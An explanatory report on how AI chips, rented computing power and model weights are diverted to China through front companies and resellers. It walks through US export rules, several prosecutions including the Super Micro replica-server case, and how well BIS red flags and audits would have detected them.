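# Detecting Covert Purchases of AI Chips, Computing Power and Model Weights Through Sellers and Intermediaries

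## How AI chips, computing power and model weights reach their users

In a covert purchase of AI technology, the seller or the government that permits the sale is mistaken about who will use the goods, where, or for what purpose. Such purchases involve four kinds of goods. AI chips are processors built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200. Computing power is the use of such chips over a network, usually rented by the hour. Access to a closed model lets a customer send it questions and receive answers while the model stays on servers its developer controls. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model.

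Few of these goods go directly from maker to user. Distributors, resellers, freight forwarders, cloud firms and account resellers stand in between, and a buyer who wants to stay hidden can deceive or recruit any of them. The result is usually called diversion, which means the movement of goods or access from the declared user or place to one the rules do not permit.

### What is restricted, and why

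Most of the restrictions are American, since US companies design the leading AI chips, and China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has described its rules of October 2022 and October 2023 as limiting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". In *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, tied AI chips to the fighting in Iran, Russia and Ukraine and to decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. Older "catch-all" provisions in the export regulations cover even ordinary goods if the seller knows that they will serve a weapons programme. Misuse of capable models is a separate worry that applies to buyers of any nationality. The rule that BIS issued in January 2025 was meant to keep advanced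 AI away from "malicious actors" generally, according to *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

These are statements of purpose, and none measures how much a given number of diverted chips would add to anyone's military power. Officials also disagree about which chip sales to allow. When BIS opened a legal route for H200 sales to China in January 2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that such sales, under controlled conditions, "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

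The law does not protect the four goods equally. Export law has covered the chips since 2022 but rented computing power only since November 2026. Access to closed models depends mostly on the developers' own terms of service. Officials nonetheless tend to treat the routes as one problem. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), two committee chairmen accused China of using smuggling, remote access and distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of that model's abilities.

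### The legal terms

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a given place or user, or for a given use. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), whether a sale needs a licence generally depends on the item's classification, the destination country, the end user and the end use. A seller knows the classification from its own catalogue, but relies largely on what the buyer tells it about the other three.

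The Entity List is the BIS list of firms to which exporters may not send controlled US goods without a licence. Since a listed firm can buy through a company with another name, a seller also has to consider the beneficial owner, the person or firm that actually owns or controls the customer, whatever the register shows. For AI chips, a headquarters test partly addresses this problem. Quartz (2026) reported in May 2026 that BIS had restated a requirement dating from November 2023, under which advanced chips need a licence if the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer operates in another country such as Malaysia. A broader measure extended controls to the affiliates of certain listed firms, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) soon suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless the suspension is extended.

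Know your customer (KYC) is the duty or practice of establishing who the buyer is and what the purchase is for. US export law imposes a narrower duty. Under *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) guidance to exporters, a seller may rely on the customer's statements, with no general duty to check them, unless something about the order is suspicious (a "red flag"). Examples include a customer with little business background and a freight forwarder named as the product's final destination. BIS published further red flags specific to AI chips in May 2025. A seller who encounters a red flag must ask questions and, if doubts remain, either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait.

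Under the knowledge standard in US export rules, a seller that is aware of a high probability of diversion is treated as knowing about it, so it cannot defend itself by saying that nobody told it outright. Deliberate ignorance is not a defense either. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns companies against telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing the real destination, and what one employee knows can count as the firm's knowledge.

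The state can carry out an end-use check, an official visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer declared and that the buyer uses them as declared. A check made after delivery is called post-shipment verification.

### How the controls changed, 2022 to 2026

The definition of an illicit sale has changed several times in four years. In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips bound for China. It redrew the performance thresholds in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just below the old ones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reported that BIS also added measures against circumvention, including the headquarters test. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that also controlled the weights of the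 most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most of the rule would have applied, that it would not enforce it. In December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy some chips. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 controlled large-scale remote access and added licence requirements for five more countries. It also formally removed the Diffusion Rule and its control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

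The January 2026 rule applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H200 performs roughly 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000; the newer B200 is well above the limit. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to US customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips match the application. The applicant must also certify that the Chinese recipient has rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use. The independent check therefore covers the chips but not their eventual users, whose identity is established only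 through the seller's certificate about the buyer's own checks. BIS says that it will routinely confirm relevant parts of these certificates by whatever methods it thinks fit.

Whether a shipment is legal now depends on its route as well as on the chip and the buyer. BIS may license the export of an H200 from the United States to a company in Shanghai, but if that company orders the same chip from stock in Malaysia, BIS still applies a presumption of denial.

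It is hard to say how much this legal trade has displaced smuggling, but the small volumes delivered suggest very little. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. According to company figures in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), nearly a third of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. But Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, found orders in the released records marked as approved but "not shipped". According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), Kessler told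 the committee in July 2026 that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says that it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also says that some of Nvidia's applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as go-betweens, a claim no court has tested. If it is right, suspect intermediaries can turn up in licensed sales as easily as in unlicensed ones.

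### One chip, from designer to tenant

Suppose an H200 chip is going to a data centre in Southeast Asia in 2025, when most buyers there needed no licence. Nvidia designs the chip, has it made in Taiwan and sells it, often on a board of eight, to a server maker such as Super Micro or Dell. Nvidia knows the serial numbers, the quantity and its direct customer. If the server maker tells Nvidia which company the finished servers are for, Nvidia has no better evidence for that than the server maker does.

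The server maker assembles and tests the machine. It sees a purchase order, a delivery address and a payment. If its engineers install the servers, they also see that the building exists and has power and cooling, which is why guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats a customer's refusal of routine installation as a red flag. Many servers, however, go to a distributor, who buys in bulk and resells them. According to BIS, when the buyer is a distributor that could never be the end user, the seller does not know who the end user is and must settle that question before shipping. In practice, it does so by asking the distributor.

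The next company in the chain is a reseller, often a smaller firm closer to the customer. It holds the customer's registration papers and a signed statement of end use, and it can see which bank account the money comes from, but it may never have visited the site. The freight forwarder that carries the crates knows the addresses and the declared contents, but normally has no reason to open the crates.

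Data centre operators have physical access to the machines but may know little about their use. Some operators own their servers. Others rent out floor space, electricity and cooling to companies that bring their own, and these operators can count racks and read a power meter without knowing what the machines compute or for whom. The last link is the tenant, who logs in remotely and may be renting on behalf of a third company. An inspector can find every serial number in its rack without learning anything about the tenant.

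Each firm in this chain looks only at the company it sells to. The designer learns about the real user through several companies, all of which earn money if the sale goes ahead. The government often had even less information. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that, before November 2026, the chips needed a licence for sale to about 40 countries and, anywhere in the world, to companies with headquarters in China and certain other places. A sale to an apparently local firm in Singapore fell outside both groups, so BIS had no application to examine.

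### Computing power, model access and weights

Customers who rent computing power use the chips over a network, while the chips stay where they are. A cloud firm sees the account name, the means of payment, the internet addresses from which the customer connects and the amount of computing used. It assumes that the account holder is the real user and, for reasons of confidentiality, usually does not look at the work itself. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Nikkei Asia figures cited in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026). This is a projection, and nobody outside the cloud firms can directly measure the capacity involved. BIS gave this route as the reason for its November rule, which it said should stop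 companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

A developer that sells access to a closed model can monitor its customers more closely than a chip seller can, because every question and answer passes through the developer's servers for as long as the account is open. But it still assumes that the named account holder is the person typing and the account's only user. A reseller can buy access in its own name and pass it on to hundreds of people unknown to the developer. The developer also cannot see what happens to the answers afterwards, including whether someone trains another model on them.

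Some developers publish their model weights, and anyone may lawfully download them. Other developers keep their weights closed, storing them on their own machines and sometimes on a cloud partner's, and never intend customers to receive them. If someone copies the file, the original stays where it was, so a stocktake finds nothing missing. The copy has no identifying mark unless the developer has hidden one in it. A later buyer or hosting company has only a large file and whatever it is told about where the file came from. The US has had no separate export control on weights since November 2026, so their protection depends on the developer's own security and on the general law on theft and trade secrets.

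### The two-sided verification problem

With all four goods, the seller cannot observe the real user, and it is even less able to observe later use. A chip works for years, and a data centre that told the truth about its tenants in March may take on a different tenant in June without the chip's maker finding out.

An honest buyer can find it hard to prove that it is not a front company (a firm that buys in its own name for a buyer it conceals). A Malaysian cloud firm with no connection to China, for example, can produce a company registration, a lease, a website and a signed end-use statement, but so can a front. To set itself apart, the honest firm would have to offer something that a front could not easily fake, such as its tenants' contracts, its access logs or an unannounced visit. These would reveal its customers and prices, perhaps to a supplier that also sells to its rivals, and its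 tenants' contracts may forbid the disclosure. For sales to China, the January 2026 rule requires applicants to disclose some of this information by giving BIS a list of remote users who are in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parents have their headquarters there. The list goes to a government rather than to a competitor's supplier, but applicants compile it themselves.

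Intermediaries make detection harder because the maker can't easily tell a deceived intermediary from a complicit one. Both send it a tidy order with a plausible end user, but the law treats them very differently because liability depends largely on what each of them knew. A complicit reseller can also shield the companies above it in the supply chain, perhaps without their wanting it, by removing the warning signs before the order reaches them. A maker that receives an order with no red flags may lawfully ship, so more effective deception weakens the seller's duty to investigate.

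Regulators could require sellers to verify every customer, even when there are no red flags. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not made this a general rule, and in its guidance it refers to keeping the burden on exporters as small as it can. This approach has some merit. If most buyers are honest, most of the inquiries would fall on them, and asking the intermediary for another document would catch only careless violators. An inquiry helps more when the evidence comes from a source the intermediary does not control, such as the bank that sent the payment or an official who has visited the server room. That kind of evidence costs more to collect, and a seller who has met no red flag has little legal reason to pay for it.

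## False paperwork and front companies: four US prosecutions

Between November 2025 and October 2026, the US Justice Department announced four cases in which buyers obtained Nvidia chips for China, or tried to, by misleading a seller or customs authorities about the customer, the destination or the goods. Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in one of them. The claims below about the other defendants are prosecutors' allegations, and some of those defendants may have pleaded or received judgment since the department last announced their status. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (1 December 2026) counted 14 defendants in five prosecutions, which, judging by the numbers, are these four and the Super Micro case. It mentioned guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but mostly didn't specify which case they came from.

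### Buying inside the United States

Companies in the United States can sell restricted chips to each other without an export licence. The think tank FDD (2026) calls this a loophole because Chinese firms operating in the country can also buy chips this way, and argues that it encourages smugglers to set up American front companies. Two of the four cases began with such purchases.

The smaller case centred on Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Janford never took part in a real-estate transaction, and its two owners used it as a front to buy chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to the indictment, the group first found customers in China, then placed orders through Janford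 and a second US company. Between October 2024 and January 2025, 400 A100 chips reached China. Law enforcement stopped two later exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. More than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China paid for the scheme.

Any seller should be curious when a property company orders data-centre chips. One of Janford's owners may have realised this, since FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that he tried to rename the firm "Janford AI Solutions Realty". But prosecutors say that the man who supplied Janford, through his own electronics company in Alabama, belonged to the conspiracy. If so, the only seller who saw that the buyer was a property company had no wish to act on it, and whoever supplied the Alabama company saw only an order from an electronics firm. Agents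 had arrested all four defendants by 20 November 2025, and EconoTimes still described the case as allegations a year later.

Operation Gatekeeper, which became public in December 2025, involved far more money. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) describes Hao Global as a shell company, meaning one with little or no business of its own.

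*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), by a BIS special agent, gives the most detailed account of how the goods moved. A Houston company bought at least $60 million worth of chips from a single US technology company. The complaint does not name the buyer, but its dates and conduct match Hao Global's. In March 2025, a logistics company in China gave instructions for a consignment to go from the supplier's distribution centre to a logistics firm's warehouse in New York. Its orders gave the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions, but not the contents, which such paperwork normally includes. Men whom the Chinese company described as engineers then came to inspect and repack the goods, and the warehouse firm's representative saw Nvidia's name on the boxes.

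From there the pallets went to a New York shipping company. Its export filings between 12 March and 13 May 2025 described the goods as "adapter" parts and declared that they needed no licence. The filings left blank the field for the export classification number, the code that determines which controls apply, and listed an air-freight facility near Toronto airport as the final destination. The exporter of record was a Colorado company. Its address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company, and agents could find no valid bank account for it.

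So the US government's own export database contained a suspicious pattern for about two months, but the lead came from the warehouse firm's representative, who had seen the goods and told agents on 10 May about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, an undercover agent watched two of the engineers cover Nvidia labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. Agents removed more than $30 million worth of equipment. The owners, who believed the undercover agent had stolen it, allegedly offered him $1 million for its return and sent him the names of six people who would inspect it first. At least four of the six worked for the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, whose head, Benlin Yuan, now faces a conspiracy charge.

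Fox also says that Yuan and others prepared a false account of the customer to give BIS when it asked about the detained goods. An inquiry to the owner would have produced more false paperwork, but an agent could open the boxes in the warehouse. A court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. At the time of the announcement, Yuan and a second defendant, Fanyue Gong, were in custody awaiting further proceedings.

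### Thai companies as the declared buyers

In the case that prosecutors brought in March 2026, the seller and the chip maker stopped the sale themselves. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company in October 2023, on behalf of a company in Thailand. Of these servers, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers would not go to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

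The seller scheduled a compliance review. English asked the seller to copy two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, into the emails. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" to have nobody from the Thai company on the list. In February the chip maker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. Two months later English tried to order another 500 servers from the same seller in the name of a second Thai company, with another signed certificate, and failed again.

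CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying that the complaint "shows that our due diligence process works well". The Daily Signal reports that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off law enforcement. Nvidia's claim is fair for this order, but the signed certificate did not stop it, and the first real warning came from a blunder by the buyers. If English had kept his associates out of the correspondence, detection would have depended on the chip maker's attempt to find the end user. This is also a single case, which prosecutors could bring partly because the companies noticed something, and similar orders that nobody noticed would not have led to a complaint.

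Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. The Justice Department's announcement describes the charges as unproven allegations.

### The Earthmade records and who held them

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October 2026 on a charge of smuggling servers to China. According to the summary of the indictment in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), Lui and others bought the servers in 2023 and 2024, provided false documents about the end users, and sent the machines through Malaysia and Singapore. Exporting the servers to those two countries did not require a licence at the time. The published details identify several records that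 existed then, each held by a different party.

STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026) reports that in January 2024 Lui told an associate by email that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted 70 servers. He attached a compliance form in which the company accepted that it could not pass them on to restricted destinations. Later that month he ordered 27 of the servers from a US manufacturer for about $7.6 million, or roughly $282,000 each, an ordinary price for a server with eight H100s. The order was about 2.5% of the alleged total, and its size would not have made it stand out.

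The packing list held by the freight company showed the 27 servers travelling from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. Exporters must file an electronic declaration for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, so US customs should have had a matching record. If the servers did go to Malaysia first, as prosecutors say, both records were accurate about that leg of the journey but did not cover the next one.

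Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. Its bank could see these payments and might reasonably have wondered why freight firms were paying a computer reseller so much. But freight forwarders sometimes pay on behalf of customers, and the bank would not have known whether the goods contained restricted chips.

Prosecutors say that soon after the shipment, one of Lui's associates emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 servers had gone to China. This email was the most damaging record. The Los Angeles Times does not report what the official did with it.

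No company except Earthmade itself held enough of this to detect the scheme. The manufacturer could have come closest, because it knew which machines it had sold and who was supposed to use them, and it could have contacted that user directly or asked to see the servers running in Malaysia. But it had no access to the bank records and no clear right to question a foreign official. The US government could have obtained all four records through its own export data, a demand to the bank and a request to Malaysia, and the indictment does cite bank records and emails. But it would have needed a reason to examine this reseller among many, and in early 2024 each document looked valid on its own. The easiest way to connect them would probably have been to ask Malaysia whether 27 named servers were in Kuala Lumpur, which one of its officials apparently knew.

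Lui appeared in court on the day of his arrest, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail because he might flee.

### The red flags of May 2025, tested on the four cases

On 13 May 2025, the day agents removed the relabelled chips from New Jersey, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It lists eleven red flags and seven due-diligence steps. The Thai and Earthmade orders came before the guidance, so those sellers could not have followed it. The comparison below is meant to show what the list would have revealed.

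| Red flag | Where it would have shown | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Probably Janford; the others' buying histories are not public | A seller that asked |
| 2. An older customer's purchases rose sharply after that date | Possibly Earthmade, if it bought such chips earlier | Its suppliers, each for its own sales |
| 3. The customer gives a home address and no other site for a large quantity | No reported sign | The seller |
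| 4. The buyer or recipient has little online presence, or its website differs suspiciously between languages | Possibly the Thai orders, where the seller wanted more company details | The seller |
| 5. The installation address is unknown, or the seller cannot establish where the customer or its parent has its headquarters | The Thai orders | The server seller and the chip maker |
| 6. The recipient's business, such as freight forwarding, gives it no use for many chips | Earthmade; the Gatekeeper shipments to a freight facility | Earthmade and its bank; the New York shipper and US customs |
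| 7. The customer shares an address, or nearly so, with a party on a US restricted list | No reported sign | A seller that screens addresses |
| 8. The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Gatekeeper's Colorado company, though as exporter and not end user | The shipper or officials, by visiting |
| 9. The purchaser's address is in a place that requires a licence | One Gatekeeper invoice to a Hong Kong buyer | The New York shipper |
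| 10. The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space | Possibly the Thai orders | A seller that asked for the site |
| 11. A cloud firm cannot confirm that its users have no headquarters in China | None; the published accounts present no buyer as a cloud firm | The seller |

The first two flags cover a great many honest companies. Anyone who began buying AI chips after October 2022 triggers the first, and an earlier customer whose purchases have since grown a lot triggers the second. The market expanded so fast that most buyers trigger at least one. The flags are a reasonable place to start asking questions, but alone they are very weak evidence that a buyer is dishonest.

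Flags about a company's appearance have a different defect, because a buyer can fake the appearance. In a message that the Justice Department quotes from the Thai case, Kelly told English that the seller needed more information about his company and compared it with an established dealer that had a good website and published accounts. English replied that he had faked such things weeks earlier. A search for a website would have caught the "SANDKYAN" brand but perhaps not the Thai company.

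The sixth flag, about recipients with no use for chips, works best in these cases. A freight facility near an airport cannot run H200s, and a shipping company has no obvious need for $176 million worth of servers. But the sign appeared late in the chain, where the people who saw it were either accused of taking part or had no duty to judge the sale. The original manufacturers' documents listed other names. One invoice that agents recovered in New Jersey gave an Australian company as the purchaser of 100 H200s and Australia as the final destination.

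BIS's due-diligence steps partly address this problem. A seller should check when a new customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. Before dealing with the customer, the seller should explain the licence rules and obtain a signed certificate that identifies all the parties, the end user and the intended use. The data centre should confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that it has suitable infrastructure. BIS also recommends a visit by the supplier or a check by an independent auditor. Sites that can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers deserve extra scrutiny.

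An honest seller who compared Janford's business with its order would have exposed it at once. The certificates did not help in the Thai case or, according to prosecutors, in Earthmade's. Confirmation from the data centre looks much stronger because someone other than the buyer has to answer. A similar check stopped the Thai order. The 10-megawatt threshold would not have helped with the 27 servers. An eight-chip H100 server draws at most about 10 kilowatts, so the order needed around 0.3 megawatts, which a modest server room can supply.

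The guidance also recommends that a customer who intends to resell name the next customer and pass the export rules on to it. That would have been awkward for Hao Global and Janford, which bought as if for use in the United States. Either could have invented a domestic customer, but the seller could then have tried to contact that customer.

### What banks and freight forwarders can see

Banks see who pays whom, from which country and how often. In Gatekeeper there was a large warning sign, because more than $50 million went from China to a small Texas company over a few months. At least $1.5 million of it came directly from the Hong Kong logistics company that received the chips. Other money came through front companies, so a bank that checked only the immediate sender would have seen less. Janford's name may have helped it at the bank, since a Florida property business has an innocent reason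 to receive money from abroad.

Banks rarely learn what the money buys. A payment reference may give an invoice number but not a chip model, and "computer equipment" could mean office laptops or a rack of H200s. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. A report about a reseller with unexplained Chinese funding would have been far more informative alongside the supplier's record that the same reseller was buying H100s. But the bank and the supplier could not normally see each other's records, and customer confidentiality gives banks good reasons not to volunteer theirs.

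Freight forwarders and warehouses know the addresses, the stated contents, the weight and dimensions of the goods, and who is giving the instructions. In Gatekeeper, the New York shipper's employees told agents that someone in Hong Kong had directed the "adapter" exports to Canada. One set of papers named the Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient of 23 pieces. An accurate description of those goods would have made it obvious that they needed a licence.

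Customs can query such data for new exporters that leave the classification field blank, describe heavy pallets as minor components, and send them to freight facilities. The Gatekeeper filings match this pattern, but so might many shipments of ordinary electronics by careless firms, and a smuggler who learns of the query can enter a false code. Export data may be more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. Fox reports that the agents ran their query in May 2025, when they already had the shipper's name.

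### Warning letters

The government can also warn sellers directly, and in July 2024 BIS described several kinds of letter it sends to do so. In a "red flag" letter, BIS warns a seller that a particular customer may have diverted goods, and the seller must resolve the concern before shipping to that customer again. In an "is informed" letter, BIS requires a licence for the items or parties it identifies, even where the general rules would not. Either letter makes it hard for the seller to claim ignorance under the knowledge standard.

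The letters would suit a case like Earthmade's, where a bank and a foreign government held the evidence. If BIS had learned of the email to the Malaysian official in early 2024, a letter to the manufacturer could have stopped further orders without the agency having to prove a crime. But a letter covers only the parties it names. English allegedly replaced one Thai company with another within months, and two different Colorado companies appear in the Gatekeeper complaint. BIS does not generally publish the letters, so a customer refused by one seller can try a competitor that has received no warning. The Justice Department's announcements of the Janford, Gatekeeper and Thai cases mention no such letter.

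### Why most flagged orders are legitimate

Suppose sellers receive 10,000 orders for AI chips and 50 of them, or 0.5%, are diversions. Suppose also that a check catches 80% of the diversions and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate orders. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The check flags 40 of the 50 diversions and misses the other ten. It also flags 5% of the 9,950 honest orders, or about 498, so only about 7% of the 538 flagged orders are diversions. A compliance officer reviewing the flagged orders will find an innocent explanation more than nine times out of ten, and may start to expect one.

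The result depends heavily on how often the check flags honest buyers. If a rule such as "no purchases before October 2022" flagged half of them, it would produce nearly 5,000 false alarms along with the same 40 diversions, and under 1% of the flagged orders would be diversions. The result also depends on how common diversions are. If sellers could identify a group of orders in which 5% were diversions, perhaps large purchases by new resellers in transit countries, nearly half of the orders flagged by the original check would be diversions.

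A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Applied to the 538 flagged orders with the same error rates, it would leave 32 diversions and about 25 honest orders, so more than half of the orders still flagged would be diversions. It would also miss eight more diversions. A second certificate from the same buyer would not be independent, but a call to the data centre would be much closer to independent.

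Sellers complain that they pay for these reviews and that an honest customer kept waiting by one may buy elsewhere. The arithmetic partly supports them. If each review cost $5,000, again an invented figure, the 538 reviews would cost about $2.7 million, or $67,000 for every real diversion flagged. That is small beside a $7.6 million order, but the seller pays for the reviews and loses the sale, while the government gets most of the benefit. Delays to the 498 honest customers could easily cost more than the reviews.

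In its May 2025 guidance, BIS keeps most of the steps voluntary and directs them at new customers, especially those outside a group of mostly allied countries. It asks companies that already collect end-use statements only to consider adding its suggestions. It also threatens prosecution for companies that proceed knowing of a violation, but this threat barely applies to a firm that has found no red flags.

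The November 2026 rule is less voluntary, requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Exporters must now submit orders like the Thai one, or Earthmade's 27 servers, to BIS in advance, and officials there handle some of the false alarms that sellers used to handle. Janford and Hao Global would not have needed licences for their purchases even under the new rule, because they were American companies buying in the United States.

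## Staged servers: the Super Micro inspections

In the four cases above, sellers judged their customers mostly by documents, but a seller can also inspect the goods after delivery. Super Micro, a Californian server maker, did this with one of its largest customers, and the US Commerce Department later did too. Prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Super Micro and two other men had helped send the real servers to China, and that the conspirators put non-working replicas in the customer's warehouses for the inspectors to find.

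A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. One of the three defendants has since pleaded guilty. The claims about the other two are still allegations, and most of the details come from prosecutors.

### The alleged route to China

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder of Super Micro, a board member and its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the two worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them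 to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. The third defendant, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, was an outside contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say the group diverted at least $510 million worth to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At the $282,000 per server that Earthmade allegedly paid, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, and $2.5 billion would buy nearly 8,900. The real numbers were probably somewhat lower, because the indictment also covers servers with the newer and more expensive B200.

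Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cited unnamed sources in identifying Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and Alibaba as one of several final customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company, Alibaba denies involvement, and Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

### The holds on shipments

Super Micro's compliance team noticed Company-1 fairly early. Sales to it reached nearly $100 million in the quarter ending in June 2024. Bloomberg reports that this rapid growth led Super Micro to audit the customer and pause shipments in October. The team imposed another hold in April 2025 but quickly lifted it.

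A hold keeps the goods with the seller while someone checks whether the customer will really use them. It is the only check in this case that could have prevented a diversion, since the others took place after delivery. The conspirators could get past it with paperwork instead of replicas, and prosecutors say that the defendants and Company-1's executives supplied false records showing Company-1 as the end user. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, adds that Liaw and Chang took steps to have the holds removed. The compliance team therefore weighed its doubts against the customer's papers and the word of senior colleagues.

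The alleged $510 million diversion began at about the time the April hold ended, and in roughly three weeks it accounted for a fifth of everything Company-1 bought in two years. An honest customer in Southeast Asia also had reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to bring licence requirements to most of the region in mid-May, so the surge was a less obvious warning then than it looks now. Bloomberg found the same pattern in Thai import records, where OBON's purchases under the code for AI servers fell steeply after the October 2024 pause and climbed again in April and May. Those records are independent of Super Micro and its customer, but they show only that goods entered Thailand. To detect a diversion, someone would have had to compare them with records of goods leaving the country.

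### The August 2025 audit

In August 2025 the compliance team ordered another review and sent auditors to Company-1's warehouses to check whether the customer still had the servers it had bought. Such an audit usually checks that the right number of machines are present and that their serial numbers match the seller's list.

A replica can meet all of those conditions. The number on a sticker identifies a server only while the sticker stays on the right machine, and a buyer who has received the real servers also has their labels and boxes. The Department of Justice says that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases, and it published photographs of some that the defendants had prepared for this audit. The department did not say in its announcement whether the auditors opened any of the cases or what they concluded.

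The auditors may not have had a fair chance to inspect the servers. Prosecutors allege that Chang worked with Company-1's executives to control access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. According to Bloomberg, Company-1 also paid for one auditor's entertainment away from the site during the August visit. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* likewise reports that a company auditor was enjoying himself elsewhere when he should have been at an inspection. If these accounts are right, a better technique for spotting replicas would have done little to help that auditor, because he was away from the site.

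### The leases and the missing data centre

Super Micro also had reason to ask where Company-1 would run so many machines. Prosecutors say Chang helped produce false lease agreements suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre capacity for its purchases.

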